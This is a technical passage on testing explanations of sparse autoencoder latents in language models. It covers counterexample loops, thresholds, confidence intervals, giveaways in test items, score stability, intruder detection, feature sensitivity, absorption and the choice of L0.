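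Some of the texts are unnatural. One that activated latent 1123 begins, "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." A latent's response to such sentences may not matter much for the text a model normally processes. The paraphrases that failed to activate the latents generally read more naturally, but two of the three for latent 444 differ by only a few words, so the three are hardly separate failures.

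A bigger problem is that some of the texts Gemini wrote lack the property they were meant to have. Several "non-reasoning" texts describe practical reasoning. In one, which activated latent 14872, somebody assembling a bookshelf tries to work out which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for pre-drilled holes near the edge. If this is reasoning, the activation was correct. Some paraphrases, meanwhile, lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. One that failed to activate latent 491 is a single sentence saying that context helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. The original texts for that latent set out what to consider and in what order, and the paraphrase keeps very little of this. A latent that detects reasoning would also stay inactive on a text without any, so this result isn't evidence against the reasoning explanation.

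These examples come from the appendix, which covers only the 20 latents from one configuration, and many of the other pairs are sound. But Gemini proposed the hypothesis, wrote the texts and gave the verdict, and Ma and colleagues report no independent check of which texts contained reasoning. A few people could have sorted the texts without seeing the activations, which would have taken little effort and shown how many of the counterexamples are valid.

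The number of latents in the sample also matters. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, Gemini examined 20 of the 55 context-dependent latents from s1K. If six of the 55 had been genuine, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 6% of the time. This assumes that the loop would have correctly identified any genuine latent in the sample.

The study has no evidence on that last point, because neither the main text nor the appendices describe a control in which latents passed. Ma and colleagues could have run the same loop on latents with narrow, well-supported explanations, asking Gemini for counterexamples to those explanations instead of to "reasoning". The result of none out of 248 would be much more convincing if most of these latents had passed, but would mean very little if nearly all of them had failed too.

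### Steering and the limits of the result

Steering, which means amplifying a latent while the model generates text, doesn't settle the question either. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked latents, and accuracy never improved. On AIME (30 competition problems), it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two of the latents and stayed the same with the third. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 percentage points on GPQA. Ma and colleagues tried only one strength, twice the latent's maximum activation, and steering this strong may simply disrupt the model.

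*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes choosing latents that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely and ranking them by how well they control the model. Steering with these latents moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to right ones and raised accuracy by seven percentage points. These gains are compatible with the results of Ma and colleagues. Amplifying a latent that represents only the word "wait" would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer because it has learned to do so after that word. The latent would be useful for control without representing reasoning. A survey of the field, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), draws a similar distinction between changing a model's strategy and justifying an abstract label.

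Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single latents, which they chose by comparing activations on two kinds of text. They tested an SAE from Galichin and colleagues but picked their own candidates from it, so they may not have tested the latents that Galichin and colleagues highlighted. The results don't rule out latents that respond partly to a phrase and partly to reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents. They also don't show that SAEs can't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis, and testing it with injected phrases and paraphrases before naming the latent.

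*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes closest to providing the missing control. It tests latents for five kinds of relation found in reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each relation, a latent and an activation cut-off were fixed before testing on rewritten passages. Some passages kept the relation but lost the verbal cues, and others kept the cues but lost the relation. For backtracking, an SAE trained on chunks of text detected 66% of the passages without cues, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

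The low figure for ordinary SAEs agrees with what Ma and colleagues found. The higher figure suggests that a latent can still fire after a rewrite removes the usual phrases, at least when the writer isn't looking for ways to make it fail. But that figure measures only recall, so a latent could score as high even if it also fired on many passages that contain the cues but no backtracking. Running the chunk-level latents through the loop with Gemini would show whether any latent can pass that harder test.

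## Scoring the test and reporting the result

Suppose a scorer, using the explanation, predicts that a latent fires on 45 of 50 activating texts, 10 of 50 close negatives and none of 50 random negatives. The pooled accuracy is 90%, which hides the 20% false-alarm rate on close negatives. Testers should therefore report recall and the two false-alarm rates separately. They also have to decide what counts as firing before they count anything.

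### Setting the activation threshold

The tester should set the threshold before seeing any scores, because moving it changes which answers count as errors. Suppose a latent reaches 20 on its strongest texts, and the explanation predicts that it will fire on two texts where its activations are 0.9 and 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the first prediction is a false alarm and the second is a hit, even though the activations are nearly the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes both predictions hits.

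A threshold can also hide a failure. If the latent's activation reaches 20 on Dart code but only 2 on other code for websites, a threshold of 1 counts both as active. The explanation "code for websites" is then scored as correct on all these texts, even though the response is ten times weaker outside Dart.

Absolute thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) included a latent of the small model Pythia-160M if its activation exceeded 0.1 somewhere in the corpus. For Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model whose latents reach activations in the hundreds or thousands, they set the threshold at 100. A threshold set as a share of each latent's own maximum is easier to compare across models. One workable rule is to count a text as silent if the activation is exactly zero and as firing if it is above 10% of the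 maximum, and to leave the texts in between out of the main count. The tester should report how many texts were left out and the scorer's answers on them, then repeat the count at 5% and 20% to see whether the conclusion changes.

Graded scores, such as simulation and purity, need no threshold. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation, from 0 to 2. The tester drops the texts rated 1, ranks the rest by activation, and checks whether those rated 2 come at the top. Both scores varied a lot between random draws of texts in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, so they are better used to check a yes-or-no result than to replace it.

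### Intervals for the three rates

Here are the opening results with 95% intervals. "Near" windows are silent windows that a search rule marks as close to the activating ones, and "far" windows are the other silent windows.

| Windows | Scorer predicts firing | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Near | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Far | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 6% |

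The first two are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ windows, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ doesn't work for the far windows, because with no false alarms it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The limit in the table is the false-alarm rate at which 50 windows would produce no false alarms only 5% of the time. It equals $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

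These intervals will be too narrow if some windows are near-copies of the same text, because the calculation treats the windows as independent. For an average over many latents, the tester should resample whole latents, since all the answers for one latent depend on the same explanation.

### From the test to everyday precision

Balanced accuracy is 85% with the near windows and 95% with the far ones. Neither number estimates precision in ordinary text, because the tester chose how many windows of each kind to include.

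Suppose the corpus has a million windows, of which 1,000 are activating, 9,000 near and 990,000 far. An explanation with recall $s$ produces $N_{+}s$ hits among the $N_{+}$ activating windows. With false-alarm rates $f_{near}$ and $f_{far}$, it also produces $N_{near}f_{near}$ and $N_{far}f_{far}$ false alarms. That gives a precision of

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{+}\,s}{N_{+}\,s + N_{near}\,f_{near} + N_{far}\,f_{far}}$$

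This is the earlier precision formula with the silent windows split into two groups. The results above give 900 hits, 1,800 near false alarms and no far false alarms, so the estimated precision is 900/2,700, or 33%.

But a far rate of 6% would still produce no false alarms in 50 windows about one time in 22. At that rate, the corpus would contain 59,400 far false alarms, and precision would be 900/62,100, or about 1.4%. The test therefore can't distinguish an explanation with a precision of one third from one with a precision of about 1.4%.

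The weights also work only if the 50 near windows are a random sample of the 9,000. The 50 most similar windows probably have a higher false-alarm rate than the rest, so using them would probably overestimate the rate for the whole group. Counterexamples written by a person or language model have no corpus count, so they can't be weighted. A written paragraph about espresso on which the feature doesn't fire can show that the label "coffee" is wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often the label fails in everyday text.

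### Where to spend more samples

Varying one rate at a time over its interval shows which one affects the precision estimate most. The estimate ranges from 30% to 35% as recall varies, from 23% to 47% as the near rate varies, and from 33% down to 1.4% as the far rate varies, so extra far windows would help most. The table shows the result if these extra windows produce no false alarms.

| Far windows tested | Upper limit on far rate | Precision at that limit |
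| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30% |

At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, scoring 10,000 windows per latent costs about 60 cents for one latent and about $59,000 for 100,000 latents.

A standard result in survey sampling gives the best split between the groups. The variance of the estimated number of false alarms is

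$$\sum_h \frac{N_h^2\, f_h(1-f_h)}{n_h}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of windows tested in group $h$. For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{f_h(1-f_h)}$. If the far rate is really 0.1%, the tester should use about nine far windows for every near one. If it is 0.001%, roughly equal numbers are best. Nobody knows the rate beforehand, so it makes sense to start with a few hundred far windows and adjust.

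Each far window carries so much weight that one careless answer can ruin the estimate. A single false alarm among 50 far windows counts as 19,800 windows and lowers the estimated precision from 33% to 4%. Far false alarms are few, so a person can read every one.

The split should favor near windows if the aim is to learn what the explanation leaves out. Fifty near windows gave the tester ten false alarms to read, whereas 1,000 far windows with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give about one.

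### Giveaways in the test items

All of this assumes that the scorer's answers depend on the explanation. Sometimes the way a pipeline builds its test items reveals the answer, as in the 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia that Chen audited. The rule that checks only whether the centre token is marked scored 0.979 on those runs, while the language models scored 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model).

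A second rule uses only the number of marks in a text, which follows from the stored activations, so it doesn't depend on the marks' reconstructed positions. Silent texts carried 3.6 marks on average and activating texts 1.9, because the pipeline counted active tokens differently for the two kinds. This rule reached 0.969.

Removing one giveaway can leave another. Newer runs for 12 latents of Gemma 2 use longer windows, and the peak can fall anywhere in them. On these runs the centre rule scored only 0.552, but the mark count still scored 0.981, while the scorers reached 0.794. Chen also built items with the current version of Delphi and found that every silent text had a mark at one fixed position, compared with 4.3% of activating texts. Answering yes whenever that position was unmarked scored 0.978. Delphi had also reset its random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating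 test texts for each latent.

Chen gives a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let $S$ be a visible property of an item, such as its length or number of marks, and let $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ be its distributions over activating and silent items. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_S |p_{+}(S) - p_{-}(S)|\Big)$$

The limit is 0.5 when the two distributions match. Suppose a language model writes the close negatives as short sentences, while the activating texts are windows from the web. If 80% of the negatives and 10% of the activating texts have fewer than 25 tokens, the sum is 1.4, and a rule based only on length can reach 0.85.

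The tester can avoid this by cutting both kinds of text to the same lengths, with the peak at a random position. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each silent text the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating text, but has not built this test. Rules based on marks cannot work when detection uses unmarked text, as in SAEBench, though the texts can still differ in length and style.

Giveaways may distort the level of the scores more than the ranking. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, to simulate 49 latents from their explanations. The mean correlation was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and 0.331 on web text cut at random positions. The two sets also differ in length and composition, so the drop isn't all due to centring. Latents that scored well on one set mostly scored well on the other, with a rank correlation of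 0.732. In a planned test, Chen found no evidence that centring had changed the ranking, but with 49 latents the test could have missed a partial change.

Chen's audit also found that recomputed activations depend heavily on the marker that normally opens a text. Their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.978 with the marker but only 0.082 without it. A tester who forgets the marker could end up with negatives on which the feature doesn't activate only because the marker is missing.

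### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Even without giveaways, an explanation can score well on one set of texts and badly on another. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four corpora (the Pile, cleaned web text, Wikipedia and computer code), five random draws of ten texts from each latent's top 100, two explainers, three paraphrases of each explanation, and three SAE designs. Each condition had between 100 and 267 latents, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

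The table gives their breakdown of the variation in two of the four scores.

| Source of variation | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 38% | 60% | 39% | 46% |
| Draw of texts | 50% | 20% | 47% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 5% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| SAE design | 2% | 1% | 3% | 15% |

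The paper's main text gives different figures for some of these, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores. The columns add up to about 100% without any share for stable differences between latents, so the percentages only compare these five sources with each other. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent for legal language has little to fire on in computer code.

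For individual latents, van der Ben and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. When only the draw of texts changed, the correlation for detection scores was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. For simulation scores, it was slightly below zero for both models. The ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped between draws about twice as much as expected by chance for Pythia, and no more than chance for Apertus.

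For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations from two runs therefore don't show that their scores will be similar, so the scores need to be checked too.

Small tests probably explain part of this instability. Each detection score uses about ten activating and ten silent texts, so one changed answer moves it by about 0.05. The standard deviation of scores across latents within one draw was also only about 0.05, so one changed answer could easily reorder them. The simulation results are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes predictions for each token but its printed prompt calls for one number per text.

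Rewording the explanation affected detection scores much less than fuzzing scores. The intraclass correlation for detection was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus. For fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27, so even a faithful paraphrase changed which latents scored well. A tester who uses fuzzing should score several wordings of an explanation before concluding that it is poor.

The non-activating texts used for detection were all random negatives. With close negatives, the search rule could also vary, and nobody seems to have measured how much the score depends on it.

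### Averages over a whole SAE

Averages over many latents are much steadier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. The explanation score, which uses detection on 1,000 random latents, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. For one run on each of two SAEs, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference at

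$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores. The factor 2.776 comes from the $t$ distribution and accounts for estimating the noise from only five runs. Repeating the evaluation lowers the limit. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 standard deviations (0.009), although the paper reports 1.6 standard deviations.

When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. If errors on different latents are independent, the standard deviation for a single latent is about 0.06 ($0.002 \times \sqrt{1000}$). By this standard, a gap of 0.03 between two SAEs is reliable, but the same gap between two individual latents could easily be noise.

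A repeatable score can still be too coarse to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics varied more between the settings than chance would explain, and the explanation score was not among them. The metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly the same order (mean rank correlation 0.44), but their rankings of the four similar SAEs were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

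Chanin recommends dropping two other SAEBench metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Both test whether removing a few latents removes a concept, and at some settings scores on both got worse as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also checked several metrics on artificial data, where the right latents are known, but could not check the explanation score this way because artificial latents have no meaning to put into words.

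Two damaged SAEs give some idea of what the explanation score measures. In a smaller test with 200 latents, the intact SAE scored 0.790. Shuffling its decoder directions left the score unchanged, as expected, because detection depends only on when latents fire. An SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents scored 0.694. Comparing 0.790 with the chance level of 0.5 therefore overstates how much of the score depends on training.

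### Controls for one explanation

No single control covers every way in which a test of one explanation can go wrong.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled explanation: the scorer gets another latent's explanation with the same texts | The scorer does well whatever explanation it receives | Whether the real explanation is too broad |
| Second scorer from another model family | The result depends on one model's habits | Mistakes that both models make |
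| Human judges who don't see the activations | The scorer misread the explanation or the text | Wording so vague that people disagree too |
| Matched length and marking | The form of an item reveals the answer | Differences in style or topic |

A shuffled-explanation control worked well in Chen's test on web text cut at random positions. With shuffled explanations, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Chen also trained a small scorer that reached 0.526 on the centred snippets. An identical scorer trained without explanations reached 0.438 on the same snippets, so most of the first scorer's result didn't require reading the explanation.

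Shuffling is a weaker control for yes-or-no tests. If the new explanation is about cricket and none of the texts are, the scorer will label every text "no" and get a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, even if something else in the texts gives away the answer. It is better to swap in an explanation on a similar topic, and to also report the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

Human judges can also correct the rates. Suppose two people read the 50 near windows from the example and agree that the explanation doesn't cover three of the ten on which the scorer predicted firing. If they find no mistakes among the other 40, the near false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 14% and the precision estimate rises from 33% to 42%. Reading only the ten false alarms would bias the result in the explanation's favour, because the judges could remove false alarms but couldn't find any that the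 scorer had missed.

### A reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues ask for the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A test with close negatives needs a few more entries:

- the exact explanation, the latent and its SAE, and the versions of the explainer and scorer;
- the corpus, the window length and the number of random draws, with the spread of scores between draws;
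- the activation threshold, when the tester fixed it, and how many texts fell between silent and firing;
- the search rule for close negatives, the size of each group in the corpus, and whether the tested windows are a random sample of their group;
- recall and the near and far false-alarm rates, as counts with intervals;
- the weighted precision at the estimated far rate and at its upper limit, or a note that the weights are unknown;
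- the score with a shuffled explanation, and the best score from a rule that ignores the explanation;
- the second scorer's results, and how often human judges disagreed with the first.

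## Finding out whether the label, the latent or the test is at fault

Suppose an explanation predicts that a latent fires on a text, and the latent stays silent. The explanation may be wrong. But the tester may also have measured the activation badly, or the latent may skip some texts for no reason that a sentence could express. Rewriting the explanation only helps in the first case. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

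1. Run known activating texts through the same test. If the latent doesn't fire on those either, the test is at fault.
2. Give the failed text more context, and look at how close the latent came to firing.
3. Ask people who don't know the activation whether the explanation covers the text.
4. Check whether the activating texts have something in common when nobody sees the explanation.
5. Generate new texts like the activating ones, and count how often the latent fires.
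6. Collect the failures and look for a shared property, then for another latent that fires in their place.

### Ruling out the measurement

Shortening a text can stop a latent from firing. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut activating texts to ten tokens on either side of the active token and ran them again. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, 51% of latents fired on fewer than 90% of their own shortened examples, as did 79% in SAEs with a million. Those latents could also fail to fire on counterexamples of this length, whatever the texts were about.

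A latent can also fail to fire on a word it normally responds to when that word comes near the start of a text. In about 30% of the texts that Tian and colleagues generated, five or fewer tokens came before the target word. Most of these texts still activated the latent, but they failed more often than texts with a longer lead-in. Eight latents with high explanation scores never fired on any generated text, three of them possibly because the passages began with the target word. Testers can easily check for this by adding a neutral sentence at the front and running the text again. They should also confirm that the usual start-of-text marker is present, since Chen's recomputed activations bore little relation to the stored ones when it was missing.

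A latent in a TopK SAE can stop firing because other latents now score higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, describe a latent that ranked last among the 128 that fired, with a score only 0.022 above the cut-off. A paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved it to rank 155, so it no longer fired. Of the activations closest to the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. If a latent narrowly misses the cut-off, its failure to fire is weak evidence against the explanation. These rates may not apply to ordinary tests, because Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all tokens in a text before applying the SAE.

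The scorer may also have misjudged the text, especially if the text only partly fits the explanation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts where GPT-4o found the concept absent and 79% of those where GPT-4o found it clearly present, but only 45% of those where GPT-4o found it partly present. If human readers also disagree about a text, the tester should set it aside.

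### Why the label's own scores aren't enough

Puri and colleagues try to separate bad descriptions from bad units by looking at four scores together. Clarity measures whether texts written from the explanation activate the unit more strongly than random texts do. Responsiveness uses the same rated texts as the purity score described earlier, and is high if texts with the concept activate the unit more strongly than texts without it. Purity falls if some of the strongest activations come from texts without the concept. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

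One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". The description scores high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because it is too vague to produce the right kind of text. This pattern indicates a description that is close but too broad.

Low purity is harder to interpret. Puri and colleagues report it for a unit with several meanings, one that fires on "each" and many unrelated words, and one whose description is much too broad. The description is the main problem only in the last case. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to examine the latent without its label.

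### Intruder detection

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* uses an intruder task that needs no label. The task is to find the one text in five that doesn't activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose took the four activating texts from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the intruder from texts that activate other latents. All the texts were 32 tokens long. They marked the active tokens in the four activating texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

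They tested 56 latents from four TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters. They did the human evaluation themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to give lower scores, but the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.85, so a capable language model can do most of this evaluation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged only 27%, barely better than guessing.

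Accuracy also depended on how strongly the texts activated the latent. People reached 78% on the strongest activations. They did worse on the weakest ones but still clearly better than chance, and their accuracy on the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even there. If accuracy for a latent is high on strong activations but close to 20% on weak ones, the tester should look for noise or a second meaning in the weak ones.

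In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weakly activating text among very strongly activating ones 51% of the time. Its accuracy would be close to chance, 20%, if most latents only registered whether one concept was present. The result doesn't show whether the weak texts have a different meaning or express the same meaning less clearly.

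A latent can score high and still have more than one meaning. Suppose it has two equally common meanings and the evaluator recognises both. In half the draws, three of the four activating texts share one meaning and the fourth has the other, so the evaluator has to guess between the fourth text and the intruder. In the other half, the intruder is the only text that doesn't share a meaning with another, so the evaluator identifies it. Expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%, which is above the average that Paulo and Belrose measured. Sorting about 40 activating texts into groups by hand would reveal the two meanings much more directly.

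To investigate a particular failure, the tester can use the close negatives that the explanation got wrong as intruders, and mark the word that should have activated the latent. If people can pick out these intruders without the explanation, there is a visible difference that a better explanation could describe. If they can't, the difference may be arbitrary or one that people don't notice.

### Feature sensitivity

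Intruder detection doesn't show how many similar texts a latent skips. To measure this, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each latent, with the active tokens marked, and had it write ten new texts that varied in the same ways. They then ran the new texts through the model and its SAE:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{generated texts on which the latent fires}}{\text{all generated texts}}$$

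GPT-4.1-mini never received an explanation. In early trials, adding an automatically written explanation made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some explanations were too general.

Sensitivity estimates the precision that a perfectly worded label would have on texts like these. If a label has poor precision but the latent fires on nine of the ten generated texts, the label is probably at fault. If the latent fires on only three, a new label based on the same examples is unlikely to do much better.

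The main results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 were frequent enough and fired reliably on their shortened examples. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test with random negatives, 82 fired on at most half of the generated texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

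Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this with 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents. Annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of these failures as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent. They judged only one of the 62 failures to be unrelated.

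This is good evidence that the texts looked right to people, but people and language models can miss the same pattern. If all 15 examples for the latent that responds to the letters "coff" were about coffee, a generated text about espresso would look right to everyone. The latent would not activate on it and would get a low sensitivity score, even though the label "the letters 'coff'" would predict its behaviour very well.

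Ten texts also give only a rough score for one latent. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will fire on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time, so a tester who wants to diagnose a single latent should generate 50 or more texts.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages leave out latents that failed on their own shortened examples. Across 112 smaller SAEs, leaving out such latents raised the average from 0.83 to 0.98. Part of that increase is probably due to missing context, but the excluded latents may also be less reliable.

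### Absorption

Sometimes a latent doesn't fire on a text that fits its label because a more specific latent carries the same information. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead. The paper calls this absorption because the more specific latent also encodes the fact that the word starts with S.

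The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Because "short" starts with S, an SAE with separate latents for the word and its first letter would have to activate both on it. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and both are present with strength 1. With two latents, the basic penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower as long as the "starts with S" latent does not activate.

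Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing whenever the more specific concept was present.

To show that latent 1085 carries the information about S, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations. Latent 1085's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's was, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much "starts with S" information to the reconstruction. Of all the latents active on "short", it also had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

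They turned this into a general test with four steps:

1. Train a probe for a letter, and find the latent or latents that best predict that letter.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents stay silent.
3. Set each active latent to zero, or estimate the effect of doing so, and measure how much this hurts the model's spelling answer.
4. Count an absorption if one latent matters much more than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

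The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rates are probably higher, because the test misses cases where absorption is spread across several latents or where the main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. The rates cover only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so they don't show how often absorption affects a label such as "coffee".

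Finding another latent that fires on the failed text isn't enough to show absorption, because a latent for espresso will fire on a paragraph about espresso whether or not it has absorbed anything from a coffee latent. The evidence for latent 1085 is stronger because that latent's contribution along the probe's direction affected the model's answer.

### Mixed latents and the number of active latents

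Absorption stops a latent from firing on some texts that its label covers, which causes false alarms. If a label describes only one meaning of a polysemantic latent, the latent will also fire on texts the label doesn't cover, which causes misses. A badly chosen L0, the average number of latents active on each token, can contribute to both.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts. In one experiment, two of the five concepts were active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, four of the latents also picked up part of the fifth concept, which tended to occur with theirs. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent when theirs were present, the four latents picked up a negative part of it.

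The training objective rewards this mixing. In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 concepts were active on average, but the SAE had an L0 of only 5. Its mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0.

A mixed latent should make errors on text containing concepts that tend to occur with its own, or tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". It might not fire on a passage about both. In absorption, by contrast, a specific latent accounts for each exception. Mixing is also more widespread, since setting L0 too low damaged every latent in the larger experiment.

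One way to look for a better L0 is to measure how strongly the decoder directions line up with ordinary activations. Most concepts are absent from any given text, so most directions should barely line up with its activations. The measure is the projection about halfway down when all of them are ranked by size. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this value rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where the latents worked best as classifiers. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is less reliable when L0 is too high, and a single SAE may have too low an L0 for some latents and too high for others.

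Someone testing a public SAE can't change its L0, but can rerun the failed texts on another SAE for the same layer if the developer released several. In the first-letter experiments, latents from SAEs with a low L0 fired mostly on words starting with the right letter but missed many of them. Latents from SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer but also fired on words starting with other letters. If false alarms turn into misses at a higher L0, L0 is probably part of the problem.

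The evidence on how L0 affects sensitivity is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity generally rose with L0 and fell with dictionary size. Huang and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size hardly mattered. But they used small TopK SAEs trained on only ten million tokens, and they tested paraphrases instead of newly generated texts. The average sensitivity of rare latents in the same SAEs also varied with the texts, from 0.585 on one collection of paraphrases to 0.467 on another. A tester therefore can't assume that a higher L0 makes latents more reliable.

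### One failure, three diagnoses

Suppose a hypothetical latent has the explanation "repairs" but does not activate on "The tailor darned the elbow of the jacket." The sentence passes the measurement checks, and two readers agree that it describes a repair. The table shows what further tests might find under each diagnosis.

| Evidence | A better sentence exists | Two meanings | Arbitrary exceptions |
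| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating texts | Repairs to cars, lorries and bicycles | Engine repairs and surgery | Repairs of every kind, including clothes |
| Other silent texts | Repairs to shoes, roofs and violins | Repairs to shoes, roofs and violins | Texts with "resoled" or "caulked", but not "mended" or "fixed" |
| New texts that activate the latent | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 if written from one group of examples, 20 of 50 if written from both | 38 of 50 |
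| What predicts the failures | "Vehicle repairs" | "Engine repairs or surgery" | No short description of the concept |

Polysemanticity normally causes misses, but in the case with two meanings, the explainer used one word broad enough to cover both meanings and everything in between. If the label had been "engine repairs", the same latent would have produced misses on surgery instead.

The best single piece of evidence for the third diagnosis is a one-word edit. If the latent fires on "The tailor mended the elbow of the jacket" but not when "mended" is changed to "darned", the verb must account for the difference. Darning is always a kind of repair, so a latent for "darned" could have absorbed the repair information. To confirm this, the tester would need a probe for repairs and evidence that the "darned" latent contributes to the model's use of that information. If the probe also fails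 on "darned", the model may not represent darning as a repair at that layer, and the original latent would have nothing to detect.

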